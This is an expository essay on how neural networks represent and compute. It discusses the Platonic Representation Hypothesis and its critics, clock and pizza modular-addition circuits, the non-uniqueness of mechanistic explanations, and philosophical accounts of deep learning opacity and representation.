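Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make the bold proposal that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even different kinds of input, are converging towards "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and text are two kinds of shadow cast by the same world.

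To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues use photographs with captions. For each photograph they find the $k$ others that the vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption the $k$ others that the language model represents most similarly. If $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$ are these two sets of neighbours for pair $i$, the alignment of the models over $n$ pairs is

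$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

A score of 1 means that the models agree on every neighbour.

Language models that predicted text better shared more nearest neighbours with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more benchmark tasks were also more similar to each other. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16, which means they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. With ten neighbours and 1,024 image-caption pairs, unrelated models would score about 0.01, so the agreement is far above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

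They offer several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and a bias towards simple solutions narrows the choice further. For one family of training methods, which learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together, they also give a mathematical argument. At the optimum, the dot product of two representations is

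$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)P(x_b)} + c$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together. If thunder and lightning occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is about 1.39. Suppose a camera and a written record both capture every event without loss. Then "thunder" and "lightning" occur together as often in the text as the events do in the images, and both models learn the same similarities.

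Real images and text lose information. Huh and colleagues give two examples: words can't fully convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and a picture can't convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". They therefore expect models to align only as far as their inputs share information. Longer and more detailed captions gave higher alignment scores, which fits this expectation. Huh and colleagues also exclude from their claim systems built for a single narrow task, since these may do well with shortcuts.

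### How much of the convergence is real?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models can look more alike without being so. First, wider models start from a higher baseline on some measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities between items, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA). The CKA score for unrelated representations grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

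To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their photographs, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They then set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescaled the real score $s$ to

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20 if the threshold is 0.25.

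Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the linear CKA score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Models also did not agree on the distances between neighbours. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on which items are close to which.

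The neighbour result also depends on scale. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of photographs from 1,024 to millions and found that vision and language models agreed less on a small, fixed number of nearest neighbours. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the fall to the larger collection, where each item's nearest neighbours are closer to it. A terrier's nearest neighbours may be other dogs among a thousand photographs but terriers in the same pose among millions, and captions seldom mention the pose. Image and text models could then agree on broad groups but disagree on finer ones.

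*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that the agreement is only local. It points out that earlier comparisons changed the kind of measure along with the scale, using the order of similarities locally and geometry globally. When it compared relations at both scales, agreement at each remained after correction and generally grew with model capacity. Agreement weakened when the measure required distances to match more strictly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that there is no consensus on what object the models are supposedly converging to.

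Some critics object to the philosophy rather than the measurements. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but argues that the probability distribution of events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. If an internal state responds to dogs and also to foxes at dusk, it could represent dogs and sometimes respond wrongly, or it could correctly represent "dog or fox at dusk". Two networks that share the state would have the same neighbours on either reading, so similarity measures can't settle what the state represents.

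Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models share the disorder of their gradient-trained skull network, which they call a fractured entangled representation because the network splits single regularities into pieces and mixes separate ones together. This hypothesis and the Platonic one could both be true, though they seem opposed. Rotating a hidden layer changes what every neuron responds to but leaves all distances between inputs the same, so a nearest-neighbour score can't show whether a network keeps its regularities separate. Networks may come to agree on which photographs are similar while differing in how they compute the similarity.

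### Two ways to add on a clock

Two networks can do modular addition by different methods and still produce the same answers. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so $9+5=2$ modulo 12. In 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer added numbers modulo 113. It had learned to place the numbers on circles and add them by combining rotations.

With 12 numbers, each step on the circle is 30 degrees, so 9 sits at $\theta_a = 270°$ and 5 at $\theta_b = 150°$. The network receives their coordinates, $(0,-1)$ and about $(-0.87, 0.5)$, and can combine them with the identities

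$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$
$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b+\cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

This gives $(0.5, 0.87)$, the point at 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. The score for each possible answer $c$ is $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$, which is 1 for the correct answer and about 0.87 for the answers on either side.

Such a small margin is risky, so the network uses several circles with different step sizes. On a second circle with steps of 150 degrees, the answers 1 and 3 both score about −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the correct answer, and no wrong answer gets more than 1.

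Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that some networks trained on the same kind of problem used another method. They called the first method the clock and the second the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\;\sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right)$$

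For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies at 210 degrees, halfway between 150 and 270, and at half the circle's radius from the centre. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it lies on the circle at 30 degrees. These two midpoints are on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides of it. Every pair with the sum 2 has its midpoint on that line, and every other sum has its own line, like the cuts of a pizza. The network therefore only has to compute which line the midpoint is on.

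Unlike the clock method, this method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, which are 2 and 0 modulo 12. When the modulus is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so, and the network needs other circles to get them right. On a single circle, a pizza network's score for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are, while a clock network's does not. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart.

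"The Clock and the Pizza" reports that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could change the method it learned, and that some networks ran several methods in parallel, although the training data and correct answers were always the same. All these networks learned modular addition, and all of them add angles on circles. Only a more detailed account distinguishes the method the paper calls the clock from the one it calls the pizza.

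### Several explanations for one network

The clock and the pizza belong to different networks, or to different parts of one network. It is harder to say what a network learned if more than one explanation fits the same part of it. Suppose a network computes XOR with two hidden units and an output unit. The first hidden unit is active unless both inputs are 0, the second is active unless both inputs are 1, and the output is 1 when both hidden units are active. If we read an active unit as "true", the first unit computes OR. If we read an active first unit as "false", the same unit in the same network computes NOR, and the output unit performs a different operation on what it receives.

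In 2025, Méloux and colleagues searched for network behaviours with more than one explanation, using networks small enough to list every candidate. Researchers usually explain a behaviour in one of two ways. They may find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret it. Or they may begin with an algorithm and look for activations that carry it out. Neither approach gave a unique result. With the first, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different sets of activations.

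The second approach uses causal abstraction, which requires an algorithm to predict the effects of interventions as well as ordinary outputs. Researchers choose a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They then run the algorithm on one input, replace a variable's value with the value it takes on another input, and make the corresponding change to the network's activations. The algorithm matches if both produce the same output. This test is more demanding than probing, but its result depends on the map.

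Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm. Suppose a layer produces a different pattern of activations for each of 1,000 inputs. The map can list all 1,000 patterns and assign each one the values that the algorithm's variables should have. For an intervention, it can look up a pattern that makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

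They tested the theorem on language models with random weights, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". An untrained model can't do this task, but with a sufficiently flexible map its outputs after interventions matched the algorithm's in 100% of cases. By the same theorem, a flexible map could align a clock network with the pizza algorithm. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks revealed a similar problem with large probes, which could themselves memorise the answers.

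### Biases in the tools

Methods that place strict limits on the map can still misrepresent the network. Lampinen and colleagues argued in 2025 that networks represent simple features more strongly and more consistently than complex ones, so the most common analyses mainly detect the simple ones. Suppose a network computes an easy feature and a hard one equally reliably, but the easy feature moves the activations by 3 units in either direction and the hard one by 1 unit. The easy feature then accounts for 90% of the variance. Two networks that share the easy feature could look very similar even if they compute the hard one in unrelated ways. This might explain some of the convergence between large models.

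Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The calculation is correct, but the patterns that carry it out look meaningless to anyone without the key.

Sparse autoencoders have a different weakness, because they can find interpretable directions even in untrained networks. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained them on the activations of transformers with random weights. In an automated pipeline, a language model described each direction and another test checked the description. The pipeline rated these directions about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. Random networks preserve structure in their input, so a direction might only be responding to a particular word. An interpretable direction is therefore not enough to show that a network learned the corresponding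 feature.

Training the autoencoder may also matter less than expected. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report a study by Korznikov and colleagues in which some autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions could barely move from their random starting points. Shi and colleagues also point out that a good verbal description of a feature does not show that the network uses it. There is better evidence that GPT-4o uses the persona features Wang and colleagues found in it, because adding and subtracting them changed the model's answers.

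### How far the replies restore uniqueness

One reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. A linear map has too few adjustable numbers to memorise thousands of inputs, so if it still works on new inputs, much of its success comes from the network. But this assumes that networks store their variables linearly. In the Othello network, linear probes for black and white discs failed because the network encoded the board as "mine" and "yours". According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers who drop the linearity assumption have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, while those who keep it may reject a correct explanation because they chose the wrong variables.

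Comparison with an untrained network or with shuffled captions rules out a different set of explanations, but if two explanations both pass, it can't show which is right. For example, explanations based on the clock algorithm and the pizza algorithm would each fit a trained network better than a random one.

Predictions about new inputs and interventions can distinguish competing explanations, as the scores for nearly opposite numbers distinguished the clock from the pizza. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Reading the XOR unit as OR or as NOR gives the same predictions for every input and every change to the activations, so the two readings differ only in notation.

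In other cases, more than one account fits because of how the network itself works. If two separate circuits can each produce a behaviour, disabling either one may have no effect, while disabling both destroys the behaviour. An account that mentions only one circuit is then incomplete. The networks trained on orbits may also encode both Kepler's ellipse and Newton's force.

Some rival accounts make different predictions that nobody has tested. Suppose the network that separates wolves from dogs gives a high wolf score to photographs with snow. It may have learned to detect snow, or only a pale area at the bottom of the picture. If the two always occur together in the available photographs, their scores can't show which account is right. A photograph of a dog on white sand could help decide, but a researcher would have to think of the second account before trying that test.

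## Is what was learned hidden in a different way from how the network computes?

A researcher who has recorded every weight and activation in the network that separates wolves from dogs may still not know whether it detects snow or just a pale area at the bottom of the picture. In 2022, the philosopher Florian Boge argued that deep networks are opaque in two separate ways. H-opacity concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, and w-opacity concerns what it has learned from the data. He also claimed that w-opacity is unique to deep learning and can prevent scientists from understanding a network's discoveries.

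### What opacity is

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who developed it for computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. The same process can therefore be opaque to a physicist and transparent to a programmer, or become transparent later. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) explains that Humphreys also defined a stronger kind, essential opacity, where a person's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant elements. A simulation with more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime would be an example.

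Whether a network is opaque depends largely on which elements count as relevant. The philosopher Juan Durán counts only those that help to justify the network's results, and thorough testing may justify those results without anyone looking inside the network. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, also counts the elements people need to understand the model, so on his reading a network can be reliable and well tested but still opaque.

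Creel describes three levels of transparency. Algorithmic (or functional) transparency is knowledge of the rules a system follows, structural transparency is knowledge of how its code carries out those rules, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input. For example, someone may know that a program sorts names by swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, but be unable to find the lines of code that do this. A programmer who knows both the rule and the code may not know that a faulty memory chip changed one of the names during yesterday's run.

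With deep networks, "the algorithm" can mean three things:

- The training procedure, such as gradient descent, which is a short program that people write.
- The step-by-step computation of the trained network, meaning the multiplications and additions that turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights can print these out.
- The high-level rule that the network has come to follow, such as answering "wolf" whenever there is snow, or adding numbers by rotating around circles. Nobody writes this rule, and researchers have to discover it.

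Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, describe the training procedure as transparent at both the algorithmic and structural levels. Students in a first machine learning course often program this procedure themselves. In their view, only the trained network is opaque at these levels.

### How-opacity and what-opacity

Boge regards how-opacity as an extension of the opacity of computer simulations, because both come from the calculation's complexity. He argues that this complexity doesn't necessarily prevent people from understanding the world. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of agents move around a board according to how many neighbours of their own kind they have. Even a modest preference for similar neighbours produces segregated areas. The philosopher Emily Sullivan points out that people can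 learn this without knowing which programming language the model uses, or even whether it ran on a computer or a checkerboard.

According to Boge, Schelling's model can explain segregation because its designer began with concepts of the thing to be explained, such as neighbours and preferences. The developers of a deep network begin with concepts of the data. They decide what the inputs and outputs stand for, but they don't assign a meaning to each weight. The network may then learn features of the data that no scientist has noticed. What-opacity concerns these unknown features, and Boge finds no counterpart to them in simulations. A simulation's results also depend on its starting values, but the program alone determines how.

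According to Ratti, Humphreys used one term, "representational opacity", both for not knowing how a deep network constructs its model and for not knowing what the resulting representations refer to.

### Finding a particle without being given its mass

Boge's main examples come from particle physics. Detectors record low-level measurements, such as the momentum of each particle at right angles to the beam. Physicists combine these into high-level features, such as the mass of an earlier particle that decayed before it could reach the detector. If it decayed into two particles whose own masses are negligible, its mass $m$ follows from their energies and the angle $\theta$ between them:

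$$m^2 = 2E_1E_2(1-\cos\theta)$$

Mass and energy are both in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), with the speed of light set to 1. Two particles of 62.5 GeV that fly off in opposite directions give a mass of 125 GeV. So do two particles of 125 GeV at an angle of 60 degrees. The measurements look different, and only a nonlinear combination of them shows that the two pairs have the same mass.

In 2014, Baldi and colleagues tested whether deep networks need physicists to calculate such features for them. They used several methods to separate the signal (collisions that produce the particle of interest) from the background (all the others) in simulated data. Shallow networks and boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees of yes-or-no questions, relied heavily on the high-level features. Deep networks did better than both with the low-level measurements alone, and adding the high-level features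 improved them only modestly. Baldi and colleagues concluded that the deep networks were automatically discovering the insight in those features.

This result shows that a deep network can extract most of the useful information from the raw measurements. The network may not be calculating the mass, though, since another combination of the measurements might separate the collisions equally well. Researchers could test this by probing the hidden layers for mass and then changing the encoded value.

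Boge finds a similar case in biology. In 2020, Senior and colleagues trained a network to predict distances between the amino acids of a protein, then used an attribution method to estimate how much each part of the input affected a prediction. For amino acids in direct contact, the pairs that most influenced the prediction lay within or between the local folds containing those amino acids. The network apparently used information about protein substructures that is not plainly visible in a list of amino acids.

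### Planing away a variable

In 2018, Chang and colleagues looked for the variables that make such predictions possible. They simulated two versions of a hypothetical particle, one that interacts equally with left-handed and right-handed particles and one that interacts only with left-handed ones. Handedness describes how a particle's spin relates to its motion. The two versions produce different distributions of angles among the detectable particles, which physicists describe with a quantity called the rapidity difference.

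Their method, data planing, is named after smoothing wood with a plane. They choose a variable and weight each event by the inverse of how common its value is. This flattens the variable's distribution, so the variable no longer helps distinguish signal from background. If performance then falls, the variable carried useful information.

The table applies this to mass in an invented set of 100 signal and 100 background events. The signal has 20 low-mass events, so each gets a weight of 1/20, and 80 high-mass events, which get 1/80 each. For the background, the counts and weights are reversed.

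| Mass | Rapidity difference | Signal events | Background events | Weighted signal | Weighted background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Small | 15 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Low | Large | 5 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| High | Small | 60 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| High | Large | 20 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Before planing, the most accurate rule is to call every high-mass event signal, which is right 80% of the time. After planing, low and high mass each have a total weight of 1 for both signal and background, so mass no longer helps tell them apart. A small rapidity difference still favours signal, by 0.75 to 0.50, and using it gives an accuracy of $(0.75+0.75+0.50+0.50)/4$, or 62.5%. Flattening the rapidity difference as well makes all the weights equal and lowers accuracy to chance level, 50%. If the signal had been evenly divided between small and large differences from the start, flattening mass alone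 would have reduced accuracy to 50%.

Chang and colleagues identified which variables mattered to the network without examining its hidden layers. When the new particle interacted equally with left- and right-handed particles, flattening the mass alone destroyed the network's ability to recognise the signal. When it interacted only with left-handed particles, the network kept some of this ability until they flattened the rapidity difference too.

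However, they trained new networks on the weighted events, so planing shows what can be learned from the data, not what the original network used. The same problem arose when Kim and colleagues trained new disease classifiers after removing race from their X-ray representations. In the table, a classifier that ignores the rapidity difference has the highest possible accuracy, yet planing shows that the rapidity difference is informative. It is safer to infer what the original network used when new networks can only guess after one variable is flattened, because the original must then have used that variable or something closely related to it.

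Boge describes a method by Faucett and colleagues that compares physics-inspired variables with a trained network's decisions. This avoids the problem of retraining, but agreement with the decisions doesn't prove that the network computes those variables.

### The independence criterion

Boge proposes a criterion to show that how-opacity and what-opacity are separate dimensions. Two features of a process's opacity are independent if researchers can address them using non-overlapping sets of variables that refer to different features of the process.

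Boge's example for how-opacity is Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's information-bottleneck study, which tracked how much information hidden layers carried about inputs and labels. The inputs were arbitrary patterns, and what they stood for didn't matter. His example for what-opacity is the planing study, which varied physical quantities and measured overall performance. How the network's layers changed during training didn't matter there. Boge accepts that many explanation methods reduce both kinds of opacity together. His argument requires only that, for each kind, at least one method addresses it without the other.

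Separate methods don't prove that there are separate facts. A thermometer measures the temperature of a gas, and other instruments can measure the speeds of its molecules, yet in a simple gas the average energy of the molecules determines the temperature. Similarly, a network's weights and inputs together determine which features its outputs depend on, so the network can't rely on different features while its computation stays the same.

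Boge can reply that opacity is a lack of knowledge, and that people can know a fact under one description but not under another. Someone with a complete list of molecular speeds won't know the temperature without also knowing how the two are related. Likewise, a complete list of a network's multiplications doesn't show whether the network relies on snow, but an experiment with photographs of snow may show this without revealing any weights. This is a better argument than the criterion itself, because it compares what people know instead of the variables in their methods.

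The criterion is also too easy to satisfy. Suppose an estate agent fits a linear formula for house prices. She can study how quickly the fitting procedure converges, and separately remove floor area to see how much less accurate the predictions become. These studies use different variables, so by Boge's criterion even this formula could have two dimensions of opacity, and a study of rounding errors on different chips would add a third.

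Two kinds of opacity can also be distinct but affect each other. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks tended to rely on features that were already easy to read before training, so knowing how training works can help predict what a network will learn. In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine distinguish access opacity (not understanding a system's structure and functioning), semantic opacity (not being able to give its learned information a meaning) and link opacity (not learning enough from it about the phenomenon it models). None of these can be defined in terms of another, but access opacity can cause the other two.

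### When the learned rule counts as the algorithm

The separation between how and what is clear if "how" means the step-by-step computation, but much less clear if it means the high-level rule. Anyone who knows that the network answers "wolf" when it detects snow already knows what it relies on. Boge allows how-opacity to cover all three of Creel's levels, depending on the person, and says that explanation methods for how-opacity mainly aim at functional transparency. If these methods fully succeeded, they would also remove most of the what-opacity.

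Researchers could know the whole rule a program follows and still be uncertain what its terms refer to. Suppose they find that a program answers "wolf" whenever the average brightness of the lowest fifth of the picture exceeds 0.8. They can apply this rule by hand, but they may not know that bright pixels in this part of the picture usually show snow. They have to look at the photographs to find that out, because studying the program further won't help.

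Boge could narrow how-opacity to the training process and the step-by-step computation, and count the learned rule as part of what-opacity. His distinction would then survive, but it would largely become one between levels of description, similar to Creel's distinction between algorithmic and structural transparency. Its new element would be the relation between the network's variables and things in the world.

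### Training-opacity and inference-opacity

In 2023, Anders Søgaard proposed a different pair. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a particular output for a particular input. It is training-opaque if they can't say how its weights resulted from the training data. He compares the two kinds of explanation to two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis. The doctor could point to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or mention earlier patients with the same symptoms who had cancer.

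One of his arguments shows that either can occur without the other. Training starts from random weights, so there is a tiny chance that one network's starting weights exactly match another's final weights. The two networks would then be equally hard to interpret, even though only one had been trained. What-opacity resembles inference-opacity in this respect, because if the trained network relies on snow, so does its untrained double, even though the double never learned to.

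Søgaard then asked which properties of deep networks are enough to make a model opaque. To test this, he started with a transparent model, such as a small decision tree, and added one property at a time.

| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Parameters without an assigned meaning | No | No |
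| Incremental training on ordered batches | No | Yes, unless the order provably doesn't matter |

For example, a decision tree might accept red cylinders and blue boxes but reject red boxes and blue cylinders. This rule is nonlinear but easy to follow, whereas a tree with a million nested conditions would be too large for anyone to follow. Size doesn't have the same effect on training-opacity, because the parameters of some very large models are easy to trace to the data. In a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies separately estimated probabilities, each parameter can be a proportion counted in the training set.

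Incremental training makes the result depend on the order of the examples, which can happen with only two weights. A perceptron, an early kind of neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Suppose its weights start at $(0,0)$, and the training procedure adds an example to the weights whenever the perceptron wrongly rejects it. The inputs $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ should both get a "yes". If $(2,1)$ comes first, the weights become $(2,1)$. The perceptron then accepts $(1,2)$, so training stops. If $(1,2)$ comes first, the weights end at $(1,2)$. Both versions fit the training data, but on the new input $(1,-1)$ their totals are 1 and −1, so they give opposite answers.

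The order in which a network saw its training examples is easy to work out when there are only two, but practically impossible when there are millions, many of them seen repeatedly, and no record of the order. Developers could save the order and the random seed, but Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that even complete access does not make the learning process understandable. They define learning opacity as a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and of the phenomena this produces. They trace it to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems.

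The most familiar of these is sensitivity to starting conditions. Stein and Raidl illustrate it with the formula $x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n)$, which biologists use as a simple model of population growth. Starting from 0.51, it gives about 0.53 after ten steps, but starting from 0.52 it gives about 0.996. In networks, they focus on the distribution from which developers draw the starting weights. In one experiment they describe, changing one parameter of that distribution determined whether a network's training converged.

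Training also involves feedback. Each weight's update depends on the gradient, which depends on all the other weights, and each update changes the gradient. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be one reason theorists struggle to find a usable formula for the course of training in realistic networks. Researchers therefore run experiments and generalise from the results, with the usual problems of statistical inference.

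The remaining property is sensitivity to the training data and their order. In one experiment, training a network on simple shapes, such as squares and circles, before more varied ones changed how well it classified new images. In another, changing one training image in a way the eye couldn't see reversed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. But sensitivity alone doesn't imply that the opacity is irreducible. The researchers who changed the training image calculated the change in advance, using an estimate of how each training example affects predictions, so they could anticipate an effect that nobody could have seen by looking. Similarly, physicists can predict the pressure of a gas even though they can't follow every molecule.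 Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for a coarser level of description at which training is easier to analyse.

They distinguish learning opacity from prediction opacity, our ignorance of what real-world patterns a trained network encodes. But because training produces the network, they expect progress on learning opacity to help with prediction opacity too. This is compatible with Boge's distinction, unless he takes independence to mean that knowledge of one is useless for understanding the other.

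### Do only deep networks have what-opacity?

Søgaard briefly compares his distinction with Boge's and calls them loosely related. He points out that if what-opacity is unique to deep networks, it can't be the same as inference-opacity. People also attribute inference-opacity to stacked ensembles, which feed the outputs of several models into another model, and to kernel support vector machines, which classify an input by its similarity to stored examples. Søgaard adds that some other learning algorithms share the properties philosophers cite when they call deep networks uniquely opaque. He has found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque.

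The brightness rule from earlier shows that what-opacity is different from inference-opacity. The rule is so small that anyone can say why it gives a particular answer, but it may still be unclear what the rule detects in the world. The rule also counts against Boge's uniqueness claim, because it needs no hidden layers and any method that searches for a good threshold could produce it.

Boge could reply that the scientist usually chooses the variables in a traditional model. When a regression predicts blood pressure from age and weight, we already know what "age" means. Deep networks construct their own features from raw measurements, and Baldi and colleagues' results suggest that they do this much better than shallow networks or decision trees. What-opacity would then be a more serious problem for deep networks, but not unique to them. Boge's later paper is consistent with this weaker claim,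 since it discusses black-box problems in machine learning generally.

### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Sullivan doubts that opacity is the main obstacle to understanding. She argues that scientists can often learn from a model whose implementation they don't know, as with Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. The problem, in her view, is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. Schelling's model was clear in the 1970s, but there was little evidence that real neighbourhoods become segregated in the way it describes until later studies of housing provided some.

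Facchini and Termine compare link uncertainty to their own concept of link opacity. In their example, a molecular biologist wants to know how mutations cause a disease. A decision tree and a deep network may be equally opaque to this biologist because neither reveals the mechanism, so making the network as readable as the tree would not solve the problem.

Boge considers his account compatible with Sullivan's. In his analysis, scientists who want to understand a phenomenon using a deep network have to decide what the network's inputs and outputs mean, establish what the trained model represents, and connect this to the mechanisms underlying the phenomenon. What-opacity affects the second step, and link uncertainty affects the third. For example, a doctor who discovered that a network predicts heart disease from the width of blood vessels in photographs of the eye would know what the network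 relies on, but would still need evidence about how the width of those vessels is related to heart disease.

The two problems can't always be solved separately, though. Plenty of evidence may connect the appearance of a tumour to cancer, but this evidence supports a network's diagnoses only if the network uses the appearance of the tumour. Ratti warns that a network might instead classify scans using non-medical information recorded in the image by mistake. So Sullivan may be right that scientists don't need to know how a network computes, but they sometimes need to know which features it uses before they can tell what evidence would support its predictions.

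How much this matters depends on the scientists' goal, as Ratti shows with an example from cancer research. Biologists who want to explain a cancer need to match the parts of a model to genes, proteins and the interactions between them, which he considers impossible with large machine learning models. Biologists who only want to sort tumours into types can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements, so its inner representations matter much less.

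### Which opacity explanation methods reduce

In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim uses Boge's distinction to argue that many methods for explaining a network's outputs mainly make its computation more visible and leave the structure of what it learned largely unexplained. Gim concludes that reliable predictions are not enough for a strong form of trust based on explanations, which requires access to the learned structures that produce the output.

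A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a network's output. For a photograph of a wolf, it might mark the ground. This rules out the muzzle as the main clue, so what the network learned becomes a little less opaque. But snow, paleness and a lack of grass all occupy the same pixels, and the map can't show which the network responds to.

Boge is more optimistic about the tools. He argues that the ultimate aim of explaining networks in science is to understand phenomena, and that explanation methods can help by revealing which variables a network has learned to use. Scientists can then build an explanatory model with those variables. He also mentions using symbolic regression to turn what a network has learned into a readable formula. But he notes that the successful examples use well-understood benchmark data, and expects the methods to be much harder to apply to unfamiliar data. In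 the planing study, for example, Chang and colleagues could flatten the mass and the rapidity difference because physicists already had both concepts and had programmed the simulation that produced the events.

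## Can a network pick out something for which we have no concept?

If a network relied on a property that nobody had named, researchers wouldn't know which variable to flatten in a planing study. Some philosophers think deep networks may put scientists in this position. Others doubt that hidden activations are about anything in the world.

### Do activations have content?

A state has content if it is about something and can be wrong about it. For example, a map that shows a bridge is wrong if there is no bridge. Knowing which inputs raise an activation isn't enough to determine what the activation is about, as with the state that responded to dogs and to foxes at dusk.

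In his 2022 article on opacity, Boge treated the idea of a model inside the network as a metaphor, because researchers assign no meaning to the individual weights. A physicist's equation for a pendulum, by contrast, has one symbol for friction and another for the restoring force. On Boge's view, the weights would form a scientific model only if researchers interpreted them and reasoned with them as physicists do with those symbols.

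*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) distinguishes two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, a representation is a pattern of activity that affects what a system does, and every working network has such patterns. In the relational sense, a representation stands for something outside the system, as the parts of a scale model stand for the parts of a bridge. A network's inputs and outputs are representations in this second sense because researchers decide what they denote. But Duede finds no good general reason to believe that hidden units or layers stand for particular aspects of the world. He therefore groups networks with highly idealized models, such as those that simulate a flowing liquid using points that move on a grid.

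One of Duede's examples is a network that predicts a chemical property of materials from the elements in them. Its developers saw that an early layer grouped elements by their position in the periodic table and concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. He objects that this reading assumes what it should prove. He would accept a claim about what a network encodes only if the evidence didn't already assume that the network is a detailed model of its subject. Interventions can provide such evidence in particular cases. When researchers changed the encoded colour of a disc in the Othello network, its predictions changed to match the altered board.

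*Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (Räz, 2022) examines how researchers name hidden units. In network dissection, they find the image regions where a unit is most active and compare them with regions that people have labelled. If the regions overlap well with those labelled "airplane", the unit gets that name. But the name can only come from the existing list of labels, and if the list is poor, even the best match may be wrong. Overlap also doesn't settle what the unit represents, since the same pixels show both an airplane and a tube with wings. Another method lets researchers define a concept with their own examples, but they can't collect examples of a concept they don't have.

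Räz would be more confident in a name if several methods led to it. He also looks for a concept's connections to other concepts. An airplane detector that helps a network recognise both airfields and hangars is better evidence than one that only responds to airplanes.

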